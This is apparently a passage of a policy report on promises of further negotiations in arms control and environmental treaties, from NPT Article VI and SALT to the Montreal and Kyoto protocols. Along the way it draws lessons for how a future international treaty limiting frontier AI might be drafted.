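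The preamble does not support all of this. Disarmament is easier when tension is low, but high tension does not excuse a state from seeking talks, which can themselves reduce tension. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Article VI also lists nuclear disarmament separately from general disarmament. Burroughs adds that states banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 without waiting for general disarmament.

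Even if Article VI requires only effort, the nuclear powers may have breached it. Koplow (1993), in *Parsing Good Faith*, argued that the United States had violated the article because recent presidents had refused to take part in talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In a debate with Ford hosted by Carnegie (2011), the legal scholar Daniel Joyner argued that states must pursue negotiations proactively, diligently, sincerely and consistently. He concluded that the nuclear powers were not complying because they had negotiated only on arms control, which limits or manages arsenals, and not on disarmament. Ford replied that the article is shallow and requires no specific steps.

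Koplow's complaint would be easier to prove, because an open refusal to negotiate leaves a record. But Article VI does not mention nuclear tests, and Koplow accepts that the requirement is ambiguous. Joyner's distinction seems too sharp, since Article VI also covers ending the arms race, and deep cuts are a step towards zero. The distinction is more convincing when applied to talks that only set ceilings and let both sides keep large arsenals forever.

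The text and drafting history support Ford and Roscini's reading of what the parties promised over the ICJ's, but governments should still expect the ICJ to apply its own reading.

### A result that no state can deliver alone

Ford sees a deeper problem with the Court's reading, because no state can conclude a treaty alone. Suppose two nuclear powers must conclude a disarmament treaty, and one makes generous offers for ten years while the other rejects them all. If the duty is to reach the result, both are in breach, although one did everything it could. That state could have avoided breach only by accepting whatever terms the other proposed, or by disarming while its rival stayed armed. Ford calls the Court's reading "fundamentally incoherent" when applied to individual states, and Roscini agrees that the result is beyond any single state's power.

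One possible answer is that the parties owe the result collectively. That may describe the promise fairly, but a state that wants to complain still has to identify which government broke the law. Another answer is that each nuclear power can at least destroy its own weapons. But the Court said states must reach the result through negotiation, and it is hard to believe that five rivals promised in 1968 to disarm regardless of what the others did.

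The obligation makes more sense if the result determines what the negotiations must aim for. A nuclear power would then have to keep trying for as long as the weapons existed, even if an honest round of talks failed. Talks about hotlines or notice of missile tests would be useful but insufficient. A government that announced it would keep its weapons permanently would be rejecting the promised result, even if it attended every meeting. On this view, the Court's obligation of result is mostly a demanding obligation of conduct. It still differs from Ford's reading, which leaves much more room to wait for better conditions.

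The lack of a deadline is a separate difficulty. If a treaty requires a result but sets no date for it, a complaining state cannot say when the duty was breached. A court could infer a reasonable time, and more than half a century looks long, but the court would still have to decide which of the five nuclear powers had caused the delay.

An AI treaty would face the same problems if it required its members to "conclude a protocol limiting training runs". A duty of result is much more useful for steps that each state controls, such as passing a licensing law or signing a standard inspection agreement with an agency that is ready to sign.

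### Arsenals and promises since 1970

The nuclear arms race did not end at an early date. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, about fifteen years after the NPT entered into force. *Creating the Environment for Nuclear Disarmament* (2020) gives an estimate of 13,410 for 2020, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated about 12,240 for January 2025. The stockpile has fallen by more than 80 percent from its peak, and nearly all of the reduction was in the American and Russian arsenals.

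Ford treats the American share of these cuts as evidence of an excellent record under Article VI. The cuts were very large, but most followed the end of the Cold War, and they have since slowed. According to BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026), all nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces, and China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are also expanding theirs. A government can also easily reverse cuts it makes on its own. In 2017 Britain was still promising to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260.

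Review conferences have tried to supply the measures that Article VI lacks. In 1995 the parties set a target date for a test-ban treaty and called for "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. In 2000 they agreed on 13 practical steps, which included bringing the test-ban treaty into force and an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. The 2010 action plan repeated that undertaking and committed the nuclear powers to reduce all types of nuclear weapons, accelerate progress toward disarmament, and ratify the test-ban treaty.

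By 2003, the United States had declared that it no longer supported all 13 steps. The test-ban treaty is still not in force. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) counts nine states that still need to ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China.

These documents would matter more if they settled what Article VI means. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take account of any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret a treaty. Hayashi (2020), in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Disarmament*, concludes that the conference documents do not qualify because some parties were absent and those present disagreed about what they had adopted. Only 158 of 187 parties took part in 2000, and 172 of 190 in 2010. Many states without nuclear weapons regard the steps as necessary to comply with Article VI, while the nuclear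 powers treat them as options.

Hayashi's point about attendance seems too formal, because a state that stays away and never objects has arguably accepted the outcome. The disagreement is a better reason to deny that the documents are binding, but they could still help a court judge good faith. Ford denies that a state must take all of the steps, though he accepts that taking them counts in its favour. A government that drops them and offers nothing in their place should therefore find it harder to argue that it is acting in good faith.

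New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but later offered to respect the main limits for a year after the treaty expired. BASIC reports that the United States did not reciprocate. Kimball points out that the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating to limit or reduce their weapons.

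The expiry did not in itself breach Article VI, which does not require any particular arms treaty to continue. Whether either side breached the article would depend on how hard it tried to replace the expired treaty. As Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States said it had proposed talks among several nuclear powers on strategic stability and arms control. A Chinese official rejected this as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. Russia and China complained that the United States had not taken up opportunities to negotiate a follow-on treaty.

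Kimball thinks none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. That may be right, but public accusations are not enough to prove it. A tribunal would need to know how definite the American and Russian proposals were, and whether any state that refused them had offered an alternative.

### What disappeared from the 2026 draft

Less than three months after New START expired, the NPT's members met in New York for their eleventh review conference. After four weeks they failed to agree on a final document, as they had also failed to do in 2015 and 2022. The immediate cause was a draft sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and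 Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

Even the document that failed was much weaker on disarmament than the first draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that negotiators removed or weakened, including those on:

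- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean the five powers may keep their weapons indefinitely
- criticism of states that modernise or enlarge their arsenals
- no first use, a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict
- a successor to New START
- low-yield nuclear tests, and subcritical tests, which stop short of a nuclear chain reaction
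- moratoriums on producing material for weapons, and closing or converting the plants that make it
- legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none

The negotiators also dropped a reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons.

Kimball reports that the five nuclear powers also forced out passages that would have committed them to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft instead called for "constructive dialogue" as something that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". Article VI already requires the parties to pursue negotiations, so the draft was weaker than the treaty. In *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the Arms Control Association criticised the nuclear powers for rejecting language that the treaty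 itself contains. They did not get everything they wanted, since the draft still referred to Article VI and most states insisted on keeping support for the test-ban treaty despite American opposition.

The collapse left Article VI unchanged and may have spared the states without nuclear weapons a legal dispute. If the parties had adopted the text, a nuclear power could have cited it as evidence that dialogue is enough to comply with the article. Hayashi's reasoning would probably defeat that argument, since the parties clearly did not agree on what Article VI requires.

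### What better drafting could have changed

Article VI failed partly because of its wording. A state can claim to be pursuing negotiations when none are taking place, and can decide for itself which measures are "effective". But the five nuclear powers did not start negotiating the elimination of their arsenals even after the ICJ in effect added "and conclude" to the duty in 1996, so a stronger verb alone would probably have achieved little.

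A deadline would have been more useful. If Article VI had required the nuclear powers to open talks by 1972, for example, the other parties could have proved a breach without proving anyone's motives. North Korea's agreement with the IAEA shows that a deadline makes delay obvious but does not ensure compliance. The agreement was clearly late, and North Korea still built a bomb.

India and Sweden had named specific measures, but the drafters left them out because the superpowers refused to sign a treaty that included them. The 13 steps came more than thirty years later, in a form that the United States could abandon within three years. States without nuclear weapons might have done better to press for a single binding measure, such as a duty to take part in test-ban talks. That would have removed the ambiguity in Koplow's complaint, though the superpowers might well have rejected it too.

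The NPT also has no jurisdiction clause, and the Marshall Islands' cases against nuclear-armed states ended before the ICJ could consider whether anyone had breached the duty to disarm, so no international court has applied Article VI to a particular government's conduct. A court could have settled the disagreement between Ford and Joyner and made the United States justify its refusal to discuss a test ban, but it could not have produced a disarmament agreement that the parties did not want.

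Political will explains most of the rest. The same vague article was in force while the world's arsenals fell by more than 80 percent and when New START expired with no replacement. The 2026 conference broke down over Iran, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that another dispute might have made it fail anyway. It also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach consensus at the 1985 conference, when their arsenals were close to their largest.

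The NPT made the other states unusually dependent on that willingness, which no clause can create. They gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections early on in return for a promise of effort, and had no clear right to leave if disarmament stalled. An AI treaty could repeat this bargain if countries without frontier laboratories accepted inspections of their data centres immediately, while the United States and China promised only to negotiate limits on their own models later. Those countries would have the most bargaining power before joining, so that is when they could best insist on a date, a specific measure, or the right to withdraw that Sweden failed to get.

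## Promises of further talks in other arms control treaties

Article VI of the NPT is a follow-on clause, meaning a treaty provision that promises later negotiations on further measures. Governments made similar promises about other weapons, some in binding clauses and some only as political aims, with very uneven results:

| Promise | Key words | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), preamble | "determined to continue negotiations" on ending all nuclear tests | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), still not in force | 33 years |
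| Seabed Arms Control Treaty (1971), Article V | "undertake to continue negotiations in good faith concerning further measures" | No further seabed treaty | Over 55 years so far |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IX | "continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" | Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 | 20 years to an agreed text, 25 to entry into force |
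| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article XI, and Interim Agreement, Article VII (both 1972) | "undertake to continue active negotiations" on strategic offensive arms | SALT II, signed in 1979, never in force | 7 years |
| NPT conference decision (1995) on a test ban | Negotiations to finish "no later than 1996" | Treaty adopted in September 1996 | 16 months |
| The same decision, on material for nuclear weapons | "immediate commencement and early conclusion of negotiations" | No negotiated text | Over 30 years so far |

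### Twenty years to a chemical weapons ban

In the late 1960s governments disagreed over whether to ban biological and chemical weapons together. Britain proposed in 1969 to deal with biological weapons alone, which was easier because few armies relied on them. Countries that wanted a joint ban feared that nobody would return to negotiating on chemical weapons afterwards. Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention was meant to reassure them. They could also check on progress at review conferences. Article XII, as quoted in Pearson's *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, requires these conferences to examine whether the parties are carrying out "the provisions concerning negotiations on chemical weapons".

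Progress towards a chemical weapons ban was slow. The United States and the Soviet Union held their own talks in the late 1970s. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, set up a working group in 1980 but did not tell it to draft a treaty until 1984, according to the organisation that now enforces the ban (OPCW, 2020).

That April, US Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft with compulsory inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline* records that the Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, but it became the basis of the text that negotiators revised each year. The Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections in 1987. Other disputes lasted longer. Some countries wanted to link chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament, and the United States insisted until very late on a right to retaliate in kind against a chemical attack.

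In the *Final Document* (1992) of their Third Review Conference, held in September 1991, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention reaffirmed their duty under Article IX and urged the Conference on Disarmament to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention by 1992. The Conference on Disarmament adopted the text in September 1992. In January 1993, 130 countries signed the convention within three days, and it entered into force in April 1997.

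The promise of "early agreement" took two decades to produce a text. A party that complained in, say, 1982 would still have had a difficult case, because governments were meeting and had real disagreements about inspections. Article IX also did not include a standstill duty. The United States resumed making chemical weapons in 1987, after an 18-year pause, while it was negotiating to ban them.

### Missile limits and a five-year warning

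The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the Soviet Union proposed limiting only missile defences, while the United States insisted on at least beginning to limit offensive weapons. They reached a compromise in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences indefinitely, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

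The ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement contain the same sentence promising "active negotiations" on offensive arms. The Interim Agreement adds that the parties' "objective" is to conclude a fuller agreement as soon as possible. Together, these provisions create a duty to negotiate, but probably not a duty to conclude an agreement.

The United States wanted to put more pressure on the talks. FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces a statement that the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, made on 9 May 1972. He warned that if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits within five years, "U.S. supreme interests could be jeopardized", and this would be a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. The warning used the language of the treaty's withdrawal clause. It set a deadline for the talks and a consequence for missing it, but it was a unilateral statement.

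The promise of further talks also let the negotiators postpone disputes. The United States dropped its demand for an explicit ban on mobile land-based missiles and left the question for later, but warned that deploying them in the meantime would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviet Union said it expected the next talks to resolve its complaint about American submarine bases abroad. The United States rejected the reasoning behind that complaint, so the two governments still disagreed about what the next talks should settle.

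The SALT II talks opened in November 1972, six months after the signing. President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on a framework in 1974, but their negotiators then could not agree on cruise missiles or on whether a new Soviet bomber counted as a long-range weapon. In March 1977 the Soviet Union rejected two proposals from the Carter administration.

The Interim Agreement was due to expire that October with nothing to replace it. A few days earlier, each government said it would keep observing the limits while the talks continued, provided the other did too. The United States did not carry out Smith's threat. It had closed its only missile defence site in 1976, so leaving the ABM Treaty would have gained it little. When it did leave, in 2002, Bush cited terrorists and rogue states with long-range missiles in *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty* and did not blame the old talks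 on offensive arms.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) also proposes a five-year period for an AI treaty. A limit on training compute would apply from the start, and a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. It seems wise to impose the limit before a negotiation whose outcome is uncertain. However, extending the treaty would require agreement, so a government that wanted to escape the limit could wait for the treaty to expire. The missile limits stayed in force past their expiry date in 1977 because both sides still wanted them.

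Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway. According to FAS, President Reagan ended the American commitment in May 1986 and accused the Soviet Union of breaking its own. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* reports that by the end of 1989 each side exceeded at least one limit, though the United States exceeded a limit of 1,320 by only 61.

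The ABM Treaty's promise of active negotiations on offensive arms was still binding throughout this period. In December 1983 the Soviet Union protested against new American missiles in Europe by ending a round of strategic arms talks without agreeing on a date for the next one. Talks did not resume until March 1985. Breaking off talks without justification can breach a duty to negotiate, so the United States had at least an arguable complaint. But the ABM Treaty provided only for a joint commission to discuss such matters, and no court could decide whether the missiles justified the Soviet decision.

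A clause in SALT II required new talks promptly after the treaty entered into force. The treaty never entered into force, so the clause never took effect. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union still signed START I, which cut their long-range nuclear forces.

### A seabed promise that nobody pursued

The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor more than 12 miles from shore. The Soviet Union had first proposed banning all military uses of the seabed. The United States wanted to keep the underwater listening devices that tracked Soviet submarines, and the final treaty was much narrower.

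Article V was meant for governments that wanted the treaty to do more. A speaker in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, as the Geneva forum was then called, said the draft would settle the most important part of the problem and the parties would continue negotiating on the rest.

No further seabed treaty followed, probably because few governments cared. There was no arms race on the ocean floor to stop, and navies valued the equipment they already had there. SALT II would have banned missile launchers on the seabed, including in internal waters, and START I contained a similar ban until it expired in 2009. But these provisions came from negotiations over missiles and bound only a few states.

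Read literally, Article V obliges every party to continue negotiations that stopped long ago. But a party that had never proposed a measure would find it difficult to complain. Côte d'Ivoire lost part of its case against Ghana for a similar reason. The wording adds to the difficulty, because "further measures" could mean almost anything, and it is hard to accuse a government of refusing to discuss a subject that nobody has chosen.

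### The test ban and its deadline

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. Its preamble states the aim of ending all tests, but a preamble does not normally create duties, so this was weaker than the promises about chemical weapons and missiles. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union made a firmer promise in a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, under which they "shall continue their negotiations" towards ending those tests. That treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

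Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a full ban on nuclear testing from 1977 to 1980. The Reagan administration then declined to resume the talks, which Koplow later called a breach of NPT Article VI. After the Cold War, the Soviet Union, France and the United States suspended testing in 1991 and 1992, and the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a treaty in January 1994.

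In May 1995, the NPT's members set a deadline for concluding a nuclear test ban treaty, as part of the package that extended the NPT indefinitely. The commitment was political and created no new legal duty, but it had other advantages. Its subject was specific, negotiators already had a draft, and states without nuclear weapons had just made a valuable concession in return by agreeing to the extension.

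The deadline nearly passed without a treaty. The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. India objected that the nuclear powers had not accepted a timetable for disarmament. It also objected that the treaty could not enter into force unless India ratified it. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three.

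States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on time by avoiding India's veto, but it has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not even signed. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The drafters wanted every country able to build a bomb to take part, but requiring them all to ratify gave each one a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

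The treaty may still have made testing less respectable. In the 25 years after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear explosions. However, the main nuclear powers had already stopped testing or were about to stop when they signed, so the treaty doesn't fully explain why so few states tested.

### Material for weapons, and the consensus rule

In their other 1995 promise, the NPT's members called for a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Fissile material here means the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. The Conference on Disarmament had agreed that March on a mandate to negotiate the ban, so both promises began in the same forum, with many of the same supporters.

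In August 1998 the Conference set up a committee on fissile material, which met for a few weeks and achieved nothing. In the following years China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States resisted. The members agreed on a work programme in May 2009 that included fissile material, but Pakistan then prevented them from carrying it out. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would leave India with a permanent advantage in existing stocks.

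The consensus rule made this blockage easy, since any one of the Conference's 65 members can stop talks from starting. But the rule does not fully explain the blockage, because the same Conference adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus in 1992. Governments could also have taken a fissile material treaty to the General Assembly, as Australia did with the test ban, but a treaty without Pakistan would have left out one of the countries that mattered most.

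Neither India nor Pakistan belongs to the NPT, so neither had made the 1995 promises. A promise of later talks on frontier AI would have the same weakness if the United States or China did not join it.

### Did the promises cause the treaties?

The timing of SALT II is the best evidence that a follow-on clause can work. The talks opened within months, and FAS says they began in accordance with Article VII. The 1991 review conference also shows that Article IX gave governments a regular occasion to ask about chemical weapons.

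But in both clauses, states promised to "continue" talks that had already begun. By 1972 the strategic arms talks had been going on for three years, and the Conference on Disarmament dates discussions of a chemical weapons ban, by it and its predecessors, to 1961. Governments may have written the clauses because they already meant to keep talking. If so, the same interest would explain both the clauses and the later treaties.

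The chemical weapons talks also sped up too late for the clause to be the main cause. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* describes a ban that "languished" until the 1980s, when the American draft and the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War revived the talks. Paul Walker, writing for the Arms Control Association, notes that serious negotiations began in April 1984, a month after a UN report on Iraqi chemical attacks. In 1988 Iraq killed thousands of people in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. These attacks made the danger much harder to ignore, but horror alone does not explain the treaty, because Egypt's use of chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s had not prompted a ban.

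Better relations between the superpowers explain more of the final stage. John Walker, who worked for many years in the British foreign ministry's arms control unit, says in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022) that the end of the Cold War helped "in part". The change in the Soviet position on inspections removed one of the largest obstacles, and in June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. They also had less to lose by then, since the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stockpile in 1985. Better relations cannot explain the American draft of 1984, though, because relations were very poor at the time.

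Mutual interest best explains the missile talks. Both sides wanted a predictable balance, and they observed limits that had expired or had never entered into force. When relations collapsed after 1979, a binding promise to negotiate did not save SALT II. START I does not prove that negotiation clauses were unnecessary. Although the one in SALT II never took effect, the ABM Treaty required talks on offensive arms throughout the 1980s.

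The follow-on clauses probably had a modest effect. They made it awkward for a government to say a subject was closed and gave others a text to quote. Article IX may have helped the Biological Weapons Convention more than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it made a separate ban on biological weapons acceptable to countries that had wanted to ban both kinds at once.

### What went with success

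The promises that led to treaties named a specific subject, whether chemical weapons, long-range missiles or nuclear tests, while the seabed clause did not. The fissile material promise was also specific but produced no treaty, so a clear subject was evidently not enough. The more successful talks were usually already under way when governments made the promise, and the countries with the largest arsenals eventually wanted an agreement.

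Deadlines have a mixed record. The test ban deadline worked when a draft was nearly ready and the General Assembly offered a way around a veto. The five years in the American warning passed without an agreement or a withdrawal. A deadline therefore seems more useful near the end of a negotiation than at the beginning, though this rests on only two examples.

This evidence is weak because six promises are too few to separate the effect of wording from the effect of politics, and they are not independent of each other. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia were central to nearly all of them, and the end of the Cold War helped several negotiations at once. The result also depends on whether success means an agreed text or a treaty in force, since SALT II and the test ban achieved only the first. Records showing that governments negotiated because a clause required it would be much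 stronger evidence than the order of events.

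## Promises of further talks in the ozone and climate treaties

Most of the arms control treaties set some limits at once and left the harder questions for later, but environmental negotiators have often postponed the limits themselves. Under the framework method, states first join a convention that sets a goal, organises research and provides for further talks. They add limits later in protocols, which are separate treaties linked to the convention. Governments can join early because they commit to little by joining, but the limits may come too late or never. States used this method for the ozone layer in 1985 and for the climate in 1992, with very different results.

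### A convention without limits

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy this ozone. When 36 states met in Vienna in March 1985, they still disagreed about what to do. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to stop using CFCs in most sprays, as several of them already had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have let its own factories increase their output.

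The treaty they adopted, reproduced in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), does not limit CFCs. Its parties "shall take appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, but only within their means and capabilities. They must control an activity "should it be found" to be harmful. They must also co-operate in formulating agreed measures "with a view to the adoption of protocols". This follow-on clause is looser than the promises about missiles or chemical weapons because it names no substance and does not mention negotiation.

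The conference set out its plans for further talks in a separate resolution. It asked the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reconvene the group that had been drafting a CFC protocol, and authorised him to call a conference to adopt one, "if possible in 1987". It also urged all states to control their CFC emissions in the meantime "to the maximum extent practicable". This resembles a standstill duty, but it is not binding because the resolution only urges states to act.

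Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, on schedule, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, so its follow-on clause did not yet bind the governments that negotiated the Protocol. The date in the resolution probably helped them agree more than the clause did, though the discovery over Antarctica may have mattered more than either.

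The first limits were modest. Developed countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve it by the late 1990s. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* applied the 50 percent cut "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption. A government that disliked the cut therefore had to build a large coalition to stop it. The 1972 missile limits worked the opposite way, lapsing after five years unless both sides acted.

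### Tighter limits without a new treaty

The drafters expected the first limits to be wrong, and gave the parties a way to change them called adjustment. The consolidated text in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out the steps:

1. Experts assess the existing controls.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
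3. The parties try to agree by consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary, the UN official who keeps the treaty, notifies them.

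This procedure is consistent with the rule that treaties need consent, because each state accepted it when it joined. But joining requires a lot of trust. The original rule gave extra weight to the biggest users of CFCs by requiring the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. An amendment published by the Ozone Secretariat replaced that condition with the two separate majorities.

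The parties used the procedure quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed that developed countries would stop consuming the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments were binding on all parties. They took effect in September 1993, ten months after the meeting, without needing ratification by any parliament. The parties have since made further adjustments, most recently in 2018.

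Adjustment works only for substances that the Protocol already lists. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In Copenhagen they also adopted an amendment covering further chemicals, but it did not take effect until June 1994.

The parties have never needed a vote to adopt an adjustment. The voting rule is still useful, because a government that knows the others can outvote it has more reason to bargain. Nobody knows how a large producer would react if the others did outvote it, but it could leave on a year's notice.

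### Science, trade and money

Three expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs at least every four years. About 230 scientists from 30 countries took part in the tenth scientific assessment, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), hosted by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Authors, reviewers and other experts approved its summary line by line, whereas government delegates approve the equivalent summaries in the UN's climate panel. The technology panel is at least as useful to negotiators as the science panel, because it tells them which uses of a chemical already have a substitute.

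The Protocol also bans trade in the controlled substances with countries outside it, unless the parties find that an outsider is complying anyway. Once most producing countries had joined, a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for this kind of help.

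The fund is now a source of strain. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, the technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The Ozone Secretariat says the parties settled on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent money carried over. The Secretariat calls this adequate, but the total is little more than half the panel's lowest estimate.

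A committee of ten parties reviews the case of a state that misses its limits. Another party, the secretariat or the state itself can report the failure. The committee usually recommends a plan for returning to compliance, with help to carry it out, though the parties may also suspend the state's privileges under the treaty. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its exports while foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, and production there ended in 2000. This procedure makes more sense than a lawsuit when a government wants to comply but cannot, though it would be much less suitable for one that was cheating on purpose.

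### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. In its 2022 assessment, the latest published in full, the scientific panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

Single years are a poor guide to this trend. The WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and attributed its size to unusual weather. One of the scientists, Paul Newman, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

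The Protocol's weaknesses are mostly in what it leaves out. It exempts feedstocks, which are CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports the study's findings that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes. At that rate, the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and the tropics could come about seven years late. Drafters who exempt research or internal use from an AI treaty would be making a similar assumption that the exempt activity will stay small.

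Monitoring has also detected emissions that national reports missed. In the 2010s, air samples revealed unexpected emissions of one CFC. Researchers traced at least half of them to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially. The parties have done less about HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from chemical plants. The 2022 assessment found that emissions were as much as eight times larger than expected. At the Kigali meeting in 2026, the parties only encouraged states to share measurements and asked the scientists for more analysis.

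### From the climate convention to Kyoto

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change has a similar design. Its goal is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, and it asked developed countries to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels. Most lawyers read the 1990 level as an aim rather than a limit.

The climate convention has a better follow-on clause than the ozone convention. Under Article 4(2)(d), the Conference of the Parties "shall, at its first session, review the adequacy" of those commitments, and then take appropriate action. The clause specifies a body, a subject and a date, but it does not dictate what the review must find or require anyone to accept new limits.

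The review took place on time, in Berlin in 1995. The parties concluded that the commitments were not adequate and adopted the Berlin Mandate, which launched negotiations on a protocol or another legal instrument that would set numerical limits for developed countries within fixed periods. The negotiations were to finish "as early as possible in 1997". The mandate also ruled out new commitments for developing countries.

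Governments met the deadline by adopting the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. Kyoto required developed countries to cut their emissions in 2008 to 2012 by about 5 percent on average from 1990 levels. As with the 1996 deadline for a nuclear test ban, however, meeting the deadline did not ensure participation. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also committing developing countries. The United States signed Kyoto in 1998 but never ratified it. Without the United States, Kyoto could not reach its threshold for entry into force unless Russia joined, and it took effect only in February 2005.

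Article 4(2)(d) also required a second review by the end of 1998. The parties could not agree on its outcome that year, partly because they disputed whether it should cover developing countries' commitments. They have carried the item from agenda to agenda ever since. A state could hardly claim a breach, because the clause puts the duty on the conference as a whole, and the conference did take up the subject.

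### The limits that took effect on their last day

Kyoto's limits were due to run out in 2012. Under Article 3(9), limits for later periods "shall be established in amendments", and the parties had to start considering them at least seven years before the first period ended. No country had promised to accept a new limit, although the quoted phrase reads almost like a duty to conclude an agreement. Any new limit also needed the written consent of the state it applied to.

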